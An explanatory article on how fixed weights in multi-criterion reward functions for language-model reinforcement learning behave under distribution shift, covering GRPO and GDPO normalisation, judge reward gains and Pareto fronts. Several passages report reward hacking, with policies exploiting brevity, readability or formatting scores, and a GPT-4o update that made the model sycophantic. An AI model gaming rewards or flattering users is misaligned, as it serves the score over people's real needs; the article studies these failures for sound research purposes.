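# How fixed reward weightings generalise when the distribution shifts

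## What is a fixed reward weighting, and what can change around it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For a language model, an action is a whole response to a prompt or, if the model can use software tools, a whole run of tool calls ending in a response. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x.

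Developers usually want several things from a response at once. Take an assistant that should be correct, safe and brief. These criteria can conflict (a warning makes an answer safer and longer), yet the training algorithm needs a single number for each response. The usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x, y)

Here rₖ(x, y) is the response's score on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight on that criterion. Scalarisation means turning several scores into one. A fixed weighting is a set of weights that a developer chooses once and does not change.

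Suppose that each score runs from 0 to 1 and that the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for brevity. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change which of two responses gets the higher reward, so the developer has in effect chosen how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. With these weights, a gain of 0.6 in brevity makes up for a loss of 0.1 in correctness, because each changes the reward by 0.06. That trade-off may be sensible for the responses the developer had in mind. The question of how the weighting generalises is whether it stays sensible for other prompts, responses and people.

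### Where the scores come from

A program can supply some scores, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Other qualities need judgement, and a reward model is the standard way to supply it at scale. This is a second model, which learns from human or AI judgements to score responses. Its training data are mostly comparisons: for prompt x, a rater preferred response a to response b. The Bradley-Terry formula connects such comparisons to scores:

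P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is arbitrary, so a raw score doesn't measure absolute quality. Zhao also gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not how much the rater valued caution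 relative to concision. The reward model has to infer that relative value from many such comparisons, so it contains a weighting even when nobody has written one down.

Rubric rewards make the weights explicit. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model, called the verifier, marks whether the response meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A response earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and the absolute weight of each undesirable one it avoids. Dividing this sum by the total absolute weight of all the criteria gives a reward between 0 and 1. For a question about a painkiller, "states the maximum daily dose" might have a weight of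 5, "says when to see a doctor" 3, and "recommends exceeding the dose" −2. A response that states the dose, doesn't say when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend exceeding the dose earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

### From reward to policy

Many of the experiments on weighted rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the reward scores each of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives the resulting number. A positive number pushes the token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the best gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the middle two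 get 0.

If all four had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. The same applies to each criterion, so if every response in a group is equally safe, the safety term cannot change their order, however large its weight. This is why a criterion's nominal weight (the number in the formula) can differ from its effective weight (how much it affects the ranking on a given dataset).

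Most recipes also include a penalty on drift. Its purpose is to keep the policy close to a reference, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, because that is the region where the reward model saw its training data and where the text is known to be fluent. The full objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β is the price of moving. Zhao proves that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(R / β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Putting the weighted sum in place of R gives exp(Σₖ wₖ rₖ / β). So the ratios between the weights set the exchange rates among the criteria, while the size of the weights relative to β sets how far the policy moves in pursuit of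 them. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. GRPO breaks this equivalence, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the doubling. One set of weights can therefore mean different things under different algorithms, before anything about the data has changed.

### Where developers fix weights

Fixed weights appear at several levels of a training system, often together. A reward model may give separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, which a developer then adds up using fixed weights. A rubric has weights on its criteria. The drift coefficient β is also a weight, though few people list it with the others. A company training a product also combines whole objectives. For example, Wang and colleagues describe how the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mixed rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for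 helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of objective weights going wrong in a product. It describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Outsiders cannot verify this because OpenAI did not publish the weights, but it is plausible, since adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same.

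*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a training recipe with published numbers. It trains tool-using agents to be safe without refusing everything. Its rubric scores the agent from −1 to +1 on each of four dimensions: whether it uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs ("arguments") to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps. The reward is the weighted average of these scores. The weights depend on the type of task and stay fixed within each type.

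| Dimension | Weight on harmful tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on benign tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-use safety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A polite refusal would score roughly +1 on all three safety dimensions and −1 on helpfulness. An agent with those scores gets a reward of 1.0, the maximum, on a harmful task, 0.41 on a sensitive task and −0.33 on a benign task. The table thus encodes a judgement about when refusing is right, and it works because the people who generated the tasks knew each task's type.

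Two constants outside the table also act as weights. A run that hits the token limit receives −0.5 whatever it contains, and a finished run loses 0.6 if its reasoning trace is empty. An unfinished run therefore scores higher than a finished run whose rubric score is −0.7.

Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with this reward cut its average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, but also lowered its score on a test of ordinary function calling from 83.7 to 79.5. A fixed weighting can therefore work well, at least near the conditions its designers chose it for.

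### Four things that can change

The word "shift" covers several kinds of change, and evidence about one kind is a poor guide to another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue this for reinforcement learning in general in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split one step of interaction into five components that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions take effect, how the environment responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, and no method ranked first in every case. Weighted rewards for language models need a slightly different division, which the assistant with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can illustrate.

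Input shift means that the prompts, tasks or environments differ from those in use when the developer built the reward. For example, a developer might choose the weights using trivia and coding questions, where a short answer is nearly always better, and the assistant might then get questions about drug interactions. Brevity still has a weight of 0.1, but the words cut to make an answer shorter may now be the ones that matter. A change in the mix of prompts is enough to cause problems. Of the 2,353 training tasks in RUBAS, 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. Averaged over that set, with all four dimensions in use, helpfulness has only about 6 percent of the total weight. With the same table of weights but equal numbers of each type of task, it would have about 32 percent.

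Training itself causes policy-induced shift. As the policy changes, the reward has to score responses unlike those used to fit or check it. Suppose the assistant's early answers ran to a few hundred words, and shorter ones within this range really were better. Under training, the policy may learn to give one-line answers, which get full marks for brevity, contain nothing unsafe and earn partial credit for correctness. The prompts and raters have not changed. Wibowo and colleagues would not class this as a distributional shift, because in their scheme an ordinary policy update changes no component of the environment. But it matters a great deal for a learned reward. Zhao uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on responses from the same source as its training data and how well it does so on responses from the policy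 trained against it. When that gap lets the policy gain reward without serving the designer's purpose, the result is reward hacking.

In preference shift, the people or their wishes change. The raters behind the assistant's brevity score may have been paid by the task and liked short answers, while the users are students who want to see the working. The weights can then be wrong even if the prompts and responses haven't changed. Averaging over raters can hide the same problem in the original data. Zhao points out that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure for a minority of raters, whose disagreement the Bradley-Terry formula treats as noise.

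The last thing that can change is the learning context, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment in which the reward trains a policy. A team might keep the assistant's weights, prompts and raters but remove the drift penalty, which had limited how far the policy could move. A brevity weight that had only trimmed answers could then shrink them to a line. According to Wang and colleagues, the recipes for the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral both omit this penalty.

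In RUBAS, the same reward weights produced a much worse policy when the training method changed. Besides GRPO, Loye and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse responses instead of scoring new ones as the policy changes. They built the collection by sampling 12 responses per task from the untrained Qwen3-8B and ranking them with the RUBAS reward. On that model, DPO left the average risk at 37.6 percent, against 15.9 with GRPO, and function calling fell to 60.7, against 79.5 with GRPO. This is probably because, as Loye and colleagues also suggest, the fixed pairs stopped resembling what the model wrote as training went on.

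The four changes often occur together. Removing the drift penalty, for example, changes the learning context and also increases policy-induced shift, because the policy can drift further. It is still useful to distinguish the changes because they have different remedies. New raters can correct a preference shift, but they won't fix an unstable algorithm.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

The standard check on a reward model is to train it on some of the comparisons and count how often it scores the response raters preferred higher in the rest. This can detect whether the model has merely memorised the training pairs. It cannot measure generalisation in any of the senses above, because the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, response-writing models and raters, and no policy learns from the reward during the test.

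Even reward models with almost equal accuracy on separate public benchmarks can train policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that judge pairs of responses after writing out their reasons. Their accuracy on three benchmarks was 74.1 against 74.7 percent, 87.9 against 88.5, and 65.2 against 65.1. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of the same Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

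Lai and colleagues trace the difference to right answers given for wrong reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites its bulleted list. Depending on the benchmark, 37 to 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Such a judge gives formatting the weight that empathy should have. The mistake does not show in its choices while sympathy and bullets occur together, but a policy in training can separate them by adding bullets to every reply. The explanation fits the results, but the two judges also differ in other ways. A single model, Gemini 3 Pro, also both wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, though the team checked its grading against human annotators.

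Other work supports the broader point that a more accurate reward model is not always more useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is partly because plain accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm to the policy and some even help it. Weighting errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better across three families of language model, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a good guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. For training a policy, high scores are necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the training setup. The paper therefore recommends reusing the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model within one's own setup, rather than using the finished model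 as it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users, reports that its scores match the quality of the resulting policies much more closely than those of other benchmarks. This suggests that changing what the comparisons contain can make accuracy more informative.

A proper test of generalisation needs prompts from a new source, a policy trained on the reward, and judgements independent of that reward. Mahmoud and colleagues combine all three. One verifier supplies the training reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then grades the trained policy's responses on the same rubrics with the same weights, so any gap between the two totals must come from the verifier. HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, supplies the new prompts. Other judges, who never see the rubric, compare responses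 for overall quality. If they disagree with strong judges who do use the rubric, the criteria or their weights may be at fault. The panel is an imperfect standard, since its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to lose. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users, and the results looked good. But such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on ratings of the same kind, so a model that had learned to please raters could be expected to do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

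## Why can an unchanged weight have a different effect on new data?

A weight sets how much each point of a score counts toward the total, but the ranking also depends on how many points separate one response from another. A criterion's effective weight therefore depends partly on the responses. New data can change it by changing how widely the scores vary, how they correlate, or how sharply a judge's scores separate good responses from bad ones.

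### Spread and correlation

Take a reward that adds a correctness score and a coherence score with equal weights. The scores are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent scores add up, so the total has a variance of 2 and each criterion supplies half of it. Now suppose a stronger model writes the responses. Nearly all of them are coherent, and the standard deviation of the coherence score falls to 0.3. Its variance is now 0.09 and that of the total is 1.09, so coherence supplies only about 8 percent, although nobody has touched a weight. For independent criteria, the share of criterion k is

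wₖ²σₖ² / Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²

where σₖ is the standard deviation of its score. Bringing coherence back to half would take a weight 3.3 times as large.

The change also affects how responses are ranked. If the scores follow normal distributions, then among pairs that the two criteria rank in opposite orders, the total gives the same order as coherence for half of the pairs before the change and 19 percent after it.

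A smaller share is appropriate when responses hardly differ in coherence, because the choice between them should then depend on other qualities. It is a problem if the scores no longer reflect differences that users would notice, for example because most responses already get full marks.

Correlations between criteria also affect how much each one contributes to the reward's variance. Suppose a reward adds three criteria with equal weights and equal spread. If two of them correlate at 0.8 and the third is independent, each of those two supplies 39 percent of the total's variance and the third supplies 22 percent. *Purely analytic composites* (2026), a paper on combining indicators into one score, describes such shares as unknown implicit weights that come from the correlations. The implicit weights change if the correlations differ on new data.

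Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone trained language models on weighted rewards. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. An indicator's stated importance often differed greatly from its measured influence on the index. In many cases, correlations between the indicators meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance.

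*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) works out what this means for GRPO, which gives each response a number called its advantage. When the group is large and the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between one criterion's score and the advantage equals that criterion's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example above, this correlation is 0.96 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence.

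Their translation experiment added a score for accuracy to a score for how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability consistently varied more than accuracy in the training run for which they plotted both spreads. GRPO training raised the average readability of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing simplified English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36 percent of the time.

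### Coherence in two generations of data

Two datasets from NVIDIA show the spread of scores on a criterion shrinking as models improved. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected about 37,000 responses, which annotators rated from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with about 21,000 responses, mostly from newer models.

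| Attribute | Standard deviation, 2023 | Standard deviation, 2024 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 to 3.64. The team's explanation is that stronger models write coherently nearly all the time, so coherence is less useful for predicting which response is more helpful, and factual accuracy matters more.

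Multiplying each published correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness, then dividing by that of the attribute, gives the average difference in helpfulness that goes with one point of the attribute. This rose from 0.81 to 0.97 for coherence and from 0.84 to 0.94 for correctness. The correlation for coherence still fell because coherence varied less while helpfulness varied more, much as in the worked example.

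The prompts and the annotation changed along with the models, which confounds the comparison. The 2023 prompts were single requests averaging about 2,500 characters, and many included a document to summarise or rewrite. The 2024 prompts averaged about 700 characters, and over 95 percent came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In 2023, one annotator rated each response in isolation. In 2024, at least three annotators rated each response, and each rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other. The team also discarded about half of all the 2024 annotations, partly to remove disagreement. Less noise in the ratings raises correlations, which could explain some of the rise in correctness but cannot easily explain the fall in coherence.

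The 2024 team also used a fixed weighting of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. It chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on a public benchmark. When they are applied to the human ratings, a change of one standard deviation in coherence moves the total 44 percent as much as a change of one standard deviation in correctness on the 2023 data, and 29 percent as much on the 2024 data.

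### When a judge separates some criteria more sharply than others

With rubric rewards, the judge model is another source of unequal influence. It may give very different scores to responses that meet one criterion and responses that fail it, but only slightly different scores on another criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the size of this difference the reward gain. Their judge answers yes or no to the question of whether a response meets a criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". The gain Δₖ is the average score of responses that truly meet criterion k minus the average score of those that don't. Each score then splits exactly into

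aₖ + Δₖ Yₖ + εₖ

where Yₖ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not, aₖ is the average score of responses that fail it, and εₖ is whatever remains. Meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by wₖΔₖ, so this product is the effective coefficient. Since the averages run over the responses in the current group, new responses or a new judge can change the coefficient without any change in wₖ. On PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the gains of the judge Mistral-7B averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

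Fan and colleagues then ask when unequal gains reverse a ranking. Suppose response i meets more of the K criteria than response j, and all weights are equal. The difference between their rewards is

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, and it favours i whenever that average is positive. G compares the gains of the criteria that only i meets with the gains of those that only j meets. E contains the remaining terms. For example, if three criteria have gains of 8, 2 and 2, the average gain is 4. If response j meets only the first and response i meets only the other two, B is 4/3 and G is −8/3. Apart from E, response i then loses by 4/3 despite meeting twice as many criteria. In the PointRubric data, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86 percent when it was negative.

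Fan and colleagues tried to correct the unequal gains by rescaling each criterion so that all gains equal 1, but the rankings got worse, even with the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on PointRubric, and from 37.0 to 22.0 percent on a second dataset with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Rescaling sets G to zero, but it also divides each criterion's leftover term by its gain. If two criteria have equally noisy scores and gains of 8 and 2, rescaling makes the noise of the low-gain criterion four times that of the other. A low gain can be a sign that the judge cannot verify the criterion well, so the unequal gains had been limiting the influence of the judge's least reliable scores.

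Their own proposal, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores but leaves the gains unequal. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all responses and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point that keeps scores closest to their cluster's median. It raises any score below the low median to that median, and lowers any score above the high median to that median. The reward is the weighted average of the clipped scores, so a single criterion can add at most its weight times the distance between the medians to the reward gap between two responses.

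Clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in all four main comparisons, by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points over the raw scores. Averaged over three training runs, using clipped scores as the GRPO reward raised a small model's writing score from 43.3 to 52.2, while using raw scores raised it to 45.8. The ranking gains are less certain than the training result. On a separate test split with equal weights, clipping did slightly worse than the raw scores with the stronger judge (81.0 against 81.6 percent). Among the pairs that Fan and colleagues could analyse, clipping corrected 74 wrong rankings and made 35 correct ones wrong.

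The same work tests nominal weights directly. PointRubric assigns a weight of 3 to hard requirements and 1 to soft ones. Using these weights in the reward instead of equal weights lowered the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings and made no difference in two, even though the true ranking in this test used the same 3-to-1 weights.

### Normalising each criterion separately

If unequal spread in the scores distorts the weights, a developer can put every criterion on the same scale before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, does this within each group of responses. For each criterion, it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights, adds them, and rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Ichihara and colleagues had earlier proposed the same separate normalisation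 without rescaling across the batch. In their translation test, this normalisation raised the judge's preference for the trained Llama model from 36 to 69 percent.

Liu and colleagues start from a different defect of GRPO, which they illustrate with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose one response passes neither test. If the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is twice as large in the second case, so both cases give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the n − 1 formula for the standard deviation). GRPO therefore reinforces passing one test as strongly as passing two. GDPO gives ±0.71 for one test and ±1.41 for two. With equal weights, GDPO still gives no signal when each response passes a different test, because the two normalised scores cancel.

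Every criterion that varies within the group now has the same spread, so coherence's share would return to half in the worked example. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated criteria and large groups, each of K equally weighted criteria then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Correlated criteria still have unequal influence.

In mathematics training, Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 55.4 percent on problems from AIME, a difficult school contest, and exceeded the length limit in 85.6 percent of answers. Both GDPO and GRPO traded some accuracy for shorter answers, but GDPO lost less accuracy. After GDPO, the model scored 53.1 percent and exceeded the limit in 0.2 percent of answers, compared with 50.2 and 2.1 percent after GRPO.

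Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026), models trained to answer questions about images were about 2 percent more accurate on average with GDPO than with GRPO. In the coding tests in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points at three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

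### Why an easy objective can win at almost any weight

Objectives with equal spread can still differ in difficulty. In the mathematics experiment, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both methods, while correctness dropped. Liu and colleagues tried to shift priority towards correctness by lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 and keeping the correctness weight at 1. They also tested a conditioned reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of AIME answers over the length limit after training DeepSeek-R1-7B.

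| Weight on length | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the plain reward, cutting the weight to a quarter of its value still left more than 95 percent of answers inside the limit. The cut did have some effect, since accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent as the weight fell.

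An unchanged length weight can have a different effect on new data because stopping early reduces accuracy more on some problems than on others. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 60 percent of the time with long reasoning and 30 percent of the time if it stops within the limit. At a length weight of 0.5, short attempts earn an average reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and long ones earn 0.6. The policy can get the length reward on every attempt, so short attempts earn more until the weight drops below 0.3, the loss in accuracy. On an easier problem, where stopping early reduces accuracy by only 5 percentage points, the weight would have to drop below 0.05 before long attempts earned more.

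With conditioning, short attempts at the hard problem earn an average of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is now less than long reasoning earns. If the easier problem has success rates of 95 percent with long reasoning and 90 percent without, short attempts earn more there, at 1.35 against 0.95. The same weight can therefore produce long answers where they help and short ones elsewhere. The experiment fits this pattern. With the conditioned reward and equal weights, GDPO reached 57.7 percent on AIME, above the untrained model, with 12.3 percent of answers over the limit. On the easier MATH benchmark, only 1.4 percent were over.

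Lowering the weight now loosened the length limit as intended, but unevenly. Under GDPO, most of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, with almost none below 0.75. A developer who needs a strict limit would prefer the plain reward to a conditioned one. Conditioning also requires a reliable test of the harder objective. Rubrics can do something similar by grouping criteria that must be met together.

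GRPO can also cancel a small weight when every response in a group fails the main task. Only the minor terms then differ, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their weight. Four wrong answers with brevity scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get the same advantages whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.01. Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this with agents doing household tasks in a text-based game. Completing a task earned 10 points, and agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward produced advantages of about the same size, and task success fell to 1 percent or less in all three runs. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance. The weight cancels only when the extra reward supplies most of the variation within the group. Cancellation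 cannot fully explain the length results, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising and they still had only a weak effect.

### Do effective weights then depend on the batch?

An unchanged weight can have a different effect on new data mainly because its effect depends on the group of responses to each prompt. When each score is normalised separately, a weight sets the value of one standard deviation of that score. One raw point is therefore worth wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the score's standard deviation across the responses the policy has just written. Suppose correctness and coherence have equal weights. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1 in a group and coherence 0.3, one point of coherence counts as much as 3.3 points of correctness. In a group where both standard deviations are 1, the points count equally. Ichihara and colleagues note that in groups of realistic size, a criterion's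 influence is random and depends on the group.

Training changes these values systematically. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the normalised gap between passing and failing is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that pass. The gap is 2 when half of them pass and about 4 when 15 out of 16 do, so a rare failure is penalised about twice as heavily as a common one. Once every response to a prompt passes, the criterion has no effect on that prompt. The mix of prompts also matters, because a criterion can influence only the groups in which its scores vary.

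GDPO's last step rescales the summed advantages across the batch. It divides them all by the same number, so the criteria keep their relative influence and only the size of the update changes, including its size relative to the drift penalty. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without this step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that batch statistics are noisy when the batch is small.

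Dividing by a small spread also magnifies noise, as it did when Fan and colleagues equalised the gains. If a judge's scores on one criterion differ only by random noise, normalisation gives that noise the same spread as a real difference on another criterion. Chen and colleagues point out that when a score is nearly constant, the only safeguard is the tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. For GRPO, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

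Some developers prefer to keep the raw scale because it carries information. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which become nearly identical after division by the standard deviation. In a diagnostic run, training improved faster without the division. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for vehicle trajectories, raises the same objection for rewards whose scales encode priorities. But when Liu and colleagues dropped the division from GRPO in a tool-calling task, the trained model never produced the required output format, whereas under ordinary GRPO it did so 76 percent of the time. The correctness reward in that task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have been too small to matter without the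 division to amplify it.

In one example from Hu and colleagues, a single large-scale reward supplies 91 percent of the variance by which GRPO divides. They replace that divisor with one based on the correlations between the rewards, but leave the weighted sum unchanged. The new divisor raised average coding scores by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO across the four model sizes. It preserves the value of a raw point within each group, so a criterion whose scores vary little still has little influence on the ranking.

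Developers can choose what a fixed weight holds constant. Applied to raw scores, it keeps the exchange rate between points constant, but each criterion's share of the ranking varies with the data. Normalising the scores first keeps the shares roughly constant and lets the exchange rate vary. Methods that adapt the weights during training hold neither constant. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, adjusts them as objectives become saturated. With any of these methods, developers can easily measure the effective weights by logging each term's share of the variation within groups during training. Yu Wang describes such a monitor, but had recorded only batch averages and so could not recover the shares after the runs had collapsed.

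## Can one set of weights pick the intended trade-off when the options change?

Suppose a developer has solved the scaling problems above, so that a point of accuracy and a point of brevity count exactly as weighted. The weights then set an exchange rate between the two criteria, but how accurate and how brief the trained policy will be also depends on which combinations it can reach. New tasks or a new base model can change those combinations, so the same exchange rate may produce a very different policy.

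### How a weighted sum picks a point

Plot each available policy as a point, with its average accuracy on the horizontal axis and its average brevity on the vertical axis. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. For weights w₁ and w₂, all points with the same total reward lie on a straight line,

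w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity = constant

with slope −w₁/w₂. A higher constant moves the line up and to the right without turning it. The best policy is at the last point of the front that the line touches before it leaves the attainable region. With more than two criteria the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, but the argument is the same.

On a smoothly curved front, the line touches where the front has the same slope as the line. For example, if the front is the quarter circle accuracy² + brevity² = 1, equal weights pick the point (0.71, 0.71). Now suppose that on new tasks every point keeps its accuracy but has half its former brevity. Equal weights now pick (0.89, 0.22). The highest attainable brevity has fallen by half, but the brevity of the chosen policy has fallen by more than two thirds. If a developer tuned the weights on the old tasks until the brevity looked right, those weights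 can give the wrong brevity on the new ones, because they specify only a slope and the point with that slope has moved.

The change is more abrupt if the front has corners. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.48 and brevity a weight of 0.52, and two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on accuracy and brevity. The brief option wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If the best attainable brevity falls to 0.9, the accurate option wins by 0.48 to 0.468, so the choice flips from one extreme to the other. The total reward falls only from 0.52 to 0.48, so a developer who watched only the total could easily miss the flip.

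Whether the flip is a mistake depends on what the developer values. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), by Roijers and colleagues, gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. If the owner cares only about revenue, the market prices are the correct weights, and the mine should switch minerals whenever another one pays slightly better. As long as prices stay the same, those weights remain correct when the options change. But few developers value an accurate, rambling assistant about as much as a brief, useless one. The developer chose 0.48 and 0.52 because those weights gave a good result on the options available at the time.

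Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores for different objectives separate instead of adding them at the start. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) defines a family of environments in which each may have its own Pareto front, so the best policy for given weights can differ between environments.

### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

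If we add a balanced option that scores (0.45, 0.45), no weights will choose it, even though neither extreme dominates it and it is therefore on the Pareto front. With weights that sum to one, its total is always 0.45. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the extremes always totals at least 0.5. The balanced option lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line between the extremes, so a line of constant weighted total moving outwards never touches it last.

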